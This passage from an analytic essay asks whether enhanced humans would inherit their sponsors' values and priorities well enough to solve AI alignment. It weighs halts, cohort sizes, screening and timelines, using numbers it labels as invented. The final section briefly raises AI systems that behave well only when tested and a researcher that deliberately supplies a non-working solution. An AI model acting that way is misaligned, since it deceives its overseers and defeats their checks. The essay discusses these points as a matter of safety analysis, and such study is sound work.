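People who stay in the movement can also change their priorities. In a 2019 survey, about two fifths of effective altruists said they had changed their minds about which cause mattered most since joining. Many had moved from global poverty towards the long-term future, which includes AI risk. A sponsor who cares about AI would welcome those changes, but a habit of changing causes could also lead people away from AI.

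### When the founders die

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happens to a field after the people who first set its direction die or retire. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared other people's publications there with those in the specialities of similar scientists who were still alive. After a death, former collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the dead scientist published about 8 percent more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their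 papers became highly cited.

The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. Few of the dead scientists had controlled journals or grants, which would have let them block outsiders directly. But outsiders were less likely to enter a field if the scientist's collaborators had that control, or if its researchers were close-knit and already agreed on their methods.

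The study counted papers and citations, so it doesn't show that the outsiders were right or that any collaborator changed their beliefs. Some collaborators may have published less because they had lost a friend who raised the money. Still, it suggests that people can appear to share a leader's approach mainly because the leader is there, and that a field can miss good ideas while the leader remains.

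If Nora joined the alignment group in 2052, her parents' friends might still be running it. She could be much more capable than they are and think they had misunderstood the problem. A biologist in her position could wait twenty years for her field's leaders to leave, but if Nora's parents are right about AI, Nora may not have that long.

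## How much inheritance do plans to solve alignment need?

Nora's parents put their hopes in one child, but people who propose enhancement as a way to survive advanced AI are thinking of a team of adults or many thousands of children. Some of their plans could succeed even if Nora spent her life playing the cello.

### What the plans ask of enhanced people

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, governments first shut down the companies building the most advanced AI. Biologists then find a way to make some people more capable than Einstein or von Neumann, and these people work out how to build a safe superintelligence. *Why would making humans smarter help?* allows them years or decades to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares think the enhanced people would probably fail if they had to race AI companies. They invite people who dislike enhancement to support the shutdown anyway.

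Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often felt that they had discovered how to turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do it should feel different from merely feeling enlightened, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of people who now believe they have solved alignment. The plan to have enhanced people solve alignment exists because its sponsors' standards of reasoning aren't good enough, so the sponsors shouldn't want enhanced people to inherit those standards unchanged.

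Benson-Tilsen's version could succeed in more ways. He spent about a decade on alignment and has become pessimistic about it. His *FAQ*, written in August 2026, answers the objection that AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to help. In it he compares solving alignment to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in fifteen years. Enhanced people might solve it, but they might instead keep a stronger ban in force, invent better enhancement, or make society rich and sensible enough that nobody wants to gamble on AGI. In *New cause area* he is unsure whether the children would do more good by solving alignment or by finding another way to make the world safe.

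The steps depend on different kinds of inheritance:

| Step | Values | Priorities | Standards and conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt advanced AI for decades | Voters and officials want humanity to survive | They care enough about AI to keep paying for the halt | They go on believing that AI is dangerous |
| Enhance people | Parents or volunteers want greater ability | None | None |
| Let them grow up, or retrain | Ordinary human concern develops, or survives the procedure | None yet | They learn to reason better than the sponsors |
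| Solve alignment | Those who succeed don't use the result to seize power | Some choose this work | They can tell a real solution from a tempting one |
| Or persuade others to stop | They want people to live | Some choose to speak out | They conclude that AI is dangerous |

The halt needs as much inheritance as anything that follows it. Governments that agreed to it in 2030 would still have to enforce it in 2060, when many voters would have been born after it began. Most of these voters would not be enhanced, and the sponsors would not have helped raise them.

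Plans to solve alignment depend heavily on enhanced people having ordinary concern for others, because anyone who knew how to make a superintelligence serve humanity could make it serve themselves instead. The enhanced people would not need to share their sponsors' other opinions.

Inheriting the sponsors' values and ideas can even make enhanced people less persuasive. If Nora tells an AI company that its work will kill everyone, its researchers can reply that her parents raised her to think so. They would find it harder to dismiss an equally able woman whose parents never mentioned AI.

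### The reversal test

Neither plan makes sense if greater intelligence makes disaster more likely. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen gives a three-line argument that it doesn't. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of extinction. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk. He adds that this isn't a proof.

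The argument adapts an idea from *The Reversal Test* (2006), in which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord imagine a safe and affordable way to raise intelligence, and try to remove people's bias towards leaving things as they are. LessWrong's *reversal test* uses lifespan as an example. Someone who thinks it would be bad for people to live longer should either agree that shorter lives would be better or explain why the present length is right. A quantity that can take many values is unlikely to be at its best value by luck, so anyone who defends the present value should give a reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give one.

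Benson-Tilsen himself gives a possible reason in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are now. Tax inspectors, for example, can more or less keep up with tax evaders. If enhancement helped the evaders more than the inspectors, evasion could get out of control, and AI researchers could likewise outpace the officials who regulate them. The present level of intelligence might then be the safest because society has had time to adjust to it.

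The first line of the argument is also open to doubt. If nobody had an IQ above 120, advanced AI might be centuries away. Anyone who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger could reasonably say that a less intelligent humanity would have been safer, and that each extra IQ point now makes things worse.

The danger might fall again at much higher levels of intelligence. Benson-Tilsen worries that capabilities research might benefit from more people who are somewhat smart, while alignment might benefit mainly from people who are extremely smart. If so, a world where everyone gained 15 IQ points could be more dangerous than ours, and a world with thousands of people far smarter than von Neumann could be safer than either.

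The reversal test is about the intelligence of people in general, not about sponsors, so if it works, it works even if enhanced people never hear of their sponsors' views. But it depends on people's values staying roughly the same while their intelligence rises.

### Why open access changes the question

Benson-Tilsen assumes anyone will be able to use enhancement. Clinics already screen embryos for disease, and he thinks society has a strong claim to equal access once the expensive early stages are over. A movement that kept the technology for its friends would cause conflict, and he thinks the conflict would be justified. He also thinks open access tests his case more strictly, since it's harder to show that enhancement makes the world safer when nobody chooses who gets it.

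He works on reprogenetics mainly because of AI, but he doesn't want anyone to pressure parents or children by appealing to humanity's survival. A sponsoring movement that followed this rule would give up much of the influence it might hope for.

How much influence it gives up depends on the size of the cohort. The numbers in this example are invented. Sponsors have 50 enhanced children, and half of them keep the priority and become safety researchers. Among all other enhanced people, 1 percent choose safety research and 5 percent choose capabilities research.

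| Other enhanced people | Safety researchers from sponsors' families | Safety researchers from other families | Sponsors' share of safety researchers | Capabilities researchers from other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 25 | about 10 | 72% | about 48 |
| 9,950 | 25 | about 100 | 20% | about 500 |
| 99,950 | 25 | about 1,000 | 2% | about 5,000 |

In the smallest cohort, the sponsors' children account for 25 of about 35 safety researchers, so the field would shrink by almost three quarters without them. In the largest, they account for 25 of about 1,025, so the field would shrink by only about 2% if they all chose other careers.

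If the sponsors of the largest cohort kept all 50 of their children in safety research, they would gain 25 researchers. If they could instead raise the share of other enhanced people who choose safety research from 1 percent to 2 percent, they would gain about 1,000. Persuading a fifth of the 5,000 capabilities researchers to do something harmless would also do a lot of good. At this scale, the plan depends on what enhanced people in general choose to work on, which depends on the evidence about AI, salaries, the law and what their friends admire.

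The 1 percent may be far too high. An earlier invented example had 1 in 14,000 of today's very able people working on AI risk. At that rate, the 99,950 others would supply only about seven safety researchers, and the sponsors' children would be 25 of about 32. It would take about 350,000 other enhanced people to supply another 25. So open access makes the sponsors' families unimportant only if enhanced people are much more interested in AI risk than able people are now. If they aren't, the families matter a great deal, but there would still be only about 32 safety researchers, compared with 5,000 people working on capabilities.

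### Could a few exceptional researchers outweigh the numbers?

Counting researchers may be the wrong way to judge a field like alignment. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the work is hard to divide among many people, and compares it to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have shown that whole families of strategies can't settle that question, and someone who hasn't mastered those results will probably spend years on one of them. If alignment is similar, a hundred good researchers may mostly repeat one another's mistakes, and one person who can keep every known obstacle in mind may achieve more than all of them.

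Capabilities research is easier to divide among many people. Researchers have many experiments to run, can improve a partly working system, and can use other groups' new training methods. The 5,000 might therefore make good use of their numbers, while the 1,025 might not.

One person might solve the problem, but that person probably wouldn't be among the sponsors' 25. Suppose that one enhanced person in 500 (an invented figure) has the necessary mixture of brilliance, patience and judgment. The chance of finding at least one such person is about 5 percent among the sponsors' 25 and about 87 percent among the whole 1,025. This is partly why Benson-Tilsen wants large-scale enhancement.

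On the same figures, the cohort of 100,000 contains about 200 of these exceptional people. Two do safety research, ten do capabilities research, and the other 188 do something else. Sponsors might therefore achieve more by finding the 188 and talking to them than by having more children.

If a plan's success depends on two people, it can fail even if enhanced people turn out well on average. One of the two may burn out, want power, or prefer music to alignment research. The plan then depends very heavily on their values and priorities, but they needn't have got these from a sponsor.

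The ten who work on capabilities are also a problem, because if they discover a much better way to build AI, any company can use it. A solution to alignment helps only if whoever builds the AI uses it, and a brilliant researcher may find the solution too late.

### What sponsors could do

Sponsors who could enhance adults would not need to rely on inheritance, because they could choose volunteers who already had the right values and worked on AI. They could judge volunteers by their careers, what their friends say and whether they keep promises when doing so is hard. But such people may be hard to identify. In a reply to a reader, *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* names Yudkowsky as someone who has shown the necessary commitment and says no one else comes to mind as a good person to start with. Sponsors may also tend to trust whoever agrees with them.

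Even good screening leaves some risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would abuse great power. The interviewers catch 80 of the 100 and wrongly reject 270 of the other 900. That leaves 650 people, 20 of whom are dangerous. A team of 20 chosen at random from them has a 47 percent chance of including at least one dangerous member, compared with 88 percent without screening. Screening is well worth doing, but the sponsors still need a project that one bad member can't ruin. The interviewers also can only see how applicants behaved when they had ordinary abilities and others could hold them to account.

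Parents could try to select embryos for altruism as well as intelligence, but the prospects are poor with present methods. By the formula for embryo selection, a couple choosing among ten embryos could raise their child's agreeableness by about 0.3 standard deviations if their genetic score captured all the common variants Schwaba and colleagues measured and they ignored intelligence. If they gave the two traits equal weight, they would get about 70 percent of the possible gain in each.

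Germline engineering could achieve more, but its users would need to know which variants to choose. Benson-Tilsen says that personality seems much harder to model than intelligence. He opposes any work on a score for obedience, but admits that this is awkward because obedience could be correlated with traits that parents might reasonably want. Sponsors face the same problem, since using a score to select for cooperativeness might also select for children who don't argue. Such children would be more likely to keep the sponsors' views and less able to correct mistakes in them.

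A commenter on *New cause area* proposes that a charity pay for people's cognitive enhancement if they also accept a moral enhancement, such as greater empathy. The commenter concedes that somebody would have to define moral improvement. People who didn't want more empathy could also avoid the condition by buying intelligence enhancement themselves, if it were sold on an open market.

Sponsors could also teach children how to reason about AI without insisting on a conclusion, though they would probably lose some recruits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that teaching the conclusion puts 40 of the 50 children into alignment research, but only one in ten of those can recognise a flawed solution. Teaching only how to reason puts 25 into the field, and half of them can. The sponsors then get twelve or thirteen researchers who can recognise a flawed solution, instead of four. If the sponsors'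 own conclusion is wrong, the researchers who were taught how to reason are also much more likely to tell them.

Methods are also easier to offer to other people's children. A family that has never thought about AI might refuse to send a daughter to a camp about AI ending the world, but happily send her to one about mathematics and good arguments. Benson-Tilsen imagines a fifteen-year-old with a modest enhancement working as a camp counsellor for six-year-olds with strong ones. He also thinks a strongly enhanced child could have an older sibling to think with. Older children like these might make it easier to raise a child who is cleverer than any adult around her, since they would at least be closer to her in ability.

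Finally, sponsors could build institutions that outlast their families. An alignment institute can hire people who have never heard of the sponsors, so the sponsors don't need to raise researchers themselves. In the largest cohort, about 1,000 enhanced people want to do safety research. Employing them all at a hypothetical salary of $200,000 would cost $200 million a year. A movement that could fund this would do far more for the field than one that raised 50 children perfectly.

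The institute would need protection against both its staff and its founders. It could divide the work among several independent groups, require a rival group to check any proposed solution, and give nobody sole control of a finished system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such incentive problems to be manageable, but they don't describe an institution that has managed them over several generations. An institute can also preserve its founders' mistakes long after they die by hiring people who share them.

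### Is there time?

A commenter on *New cause area* points out that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen replies that 15 to 20 years might be enough, since von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics by about the age of 20. If strong enhancement took five to ten years to develop, the first enhanced researchers would start work between about 2046 and 2061, and would then need time to solve alignment.

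Benson-Tilsen concedes that if AGI comes within 15 years, reprogenetics is "almost totally useless". Many people expect it by then. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expects AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years later, so in about 30 years at the latest. The same commenter makes what they call a wild guess that strong enhancement is about 50 years away.

In *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody should be more than about 80 percent confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. He thinks AI has improved quickly mainly by copying skills that people demonstrated in huge amounts of text, and that it still lags well behind people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. Using AI to write code may not speed up the most important research if that research is held back by a lack of ideas. He says the essay collects arguments for one side.

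A commenter objects that AI companies also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can produce skills that nobody demonstrated. The commenter thinks the models of 2031 will very likely be able to learn to design such tasks and begin building their own successors, though the process might stay slow for many years. Benson-Tilsen finds parts of this plausible. If the commenter is right, AI could be doing its own research long before any enhanced child finishes school, and there might still be some time before it became uncontrollable.

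But Benson-Tilsen's defence doesn't need AGI to be far away. Suppose there is a constant chance each year that dangerous AI arrives, and that enhanced people will make the world safe in year 50. If better funding lets them do it in year 40 instead, the benefit is the chance that dangerous AI would have arrived in the ten years between. With a yearly chance h, that is

(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

He works this out for yearly chances of 5 and 10 percent. The table adds a lower and a higher one:

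| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | Chance it arrives within 15 years | Chance it has not arrived by year 40 | Reduction in risk from being safe in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 45% | 8 percentage points |
| 5% | 54% | 13% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 79% | 1.5% | 1 percentage point |
| 20% | 96% | 0.01% | 0.01 percentage points |

The 10 percent row is close to the highest confidence that Benson-Tilsen thinks anyone should have. Even at that level, ten years' faster progress would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, which is a lot if the danger is to everyone alive. At 20 percent, it would barely reduce the risk.

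The table also shows why both plans begin with a halt. If a treaty cut the yearly chance from 10 percent to 2 percent, the chance of reaching year 40 would rise from 1.5 to 45 percent, and the same ten years of faster progress would be worth about eight times as much. Enhancement would probably come too late without a halt, though Benson-Tilsen says that a halt would only postpone the danger if there were no plan for using the time.

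His calculation assumes that the enhanced people succeed in making the world safe. If they had only a one in five chance, because too few of them cared about the problem or because it was too hard, the 5 points in the second row would fall to 1. The benefit of having enhanced people sooner depends on what those people decide to do, so sponsors can't treat time and inheritance as separate problems.

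Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up and let sponsors choose people by their conduct. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that it would be faster without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Researchers looking for genes that affect intelligence can study millions of living people, while someone testing a new brain treatment might wait a year to learn about one volunteer, who might need more years to develop new ways of thinking. Animal tests are of little help because they reveal little about whether a treatment would improve philosophical thinking. So although adult enhancement needs the least inheritance, it may not arrive any sooner than genetic enhancement of children, which needs the most.

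Even before any enhanced child grew up, the prospect of abundance from human geniuses might weaken the motive to build AGI, but Benson-Tilsen presumes this effect would be small. A commenter on *New cause area* doubts there would be any effect, because the companies building AGI believe they can do it, and that AGI will be cheaper, more controllable and available sooner than enhanced humans.

### Would AI systems be safer researchers?

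The main alternative is to have AI systems do the alignment research. They already exist, and a company could run thousands of copies without waiting for children to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area* would build aligned AI first, then use it to develop human enhancement faster and more safely. This order makes sense if people can align AI without enhancement, but Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen want enhancement because they think people can't.

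Both approaches involve trusting a mind more capable than the people judging its work, so the comparison depends on how likely each researcher is to be trying to help, and on what happens if it isn't.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues, for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky and Soares, that people have a better starting point than AI systems. Millidge points out that AI systems are easier to test and correct than people. But tests are useful only if they can distinguish a system whose goal is to help from one that merely behaves well during tests.

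Enhanced people and AI systems also differ in how many independent opinions they provide. If a thousand copies of one AI system agree that a plan is safe, they may all be making the same mistake. A thousand enhanced people from different families and countries could still copy one another's opinions, but they would have had different teachers and reasons for taking up the subject. Open access to enhancement is therefore an advantage for getting independent opinions, while a cohort raised by a single movement would be more like the thousand copies.

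An enhanced person who does not inherit the sponsors' priority will usually just do something else. If an enhanced mathematician leaves the alignment group to play the cello, the group has to find a replacement. Sponsors can tolerate many such departures, but not even one researcher, human or machine, who stays and deliberately gives them a solution that does not work.
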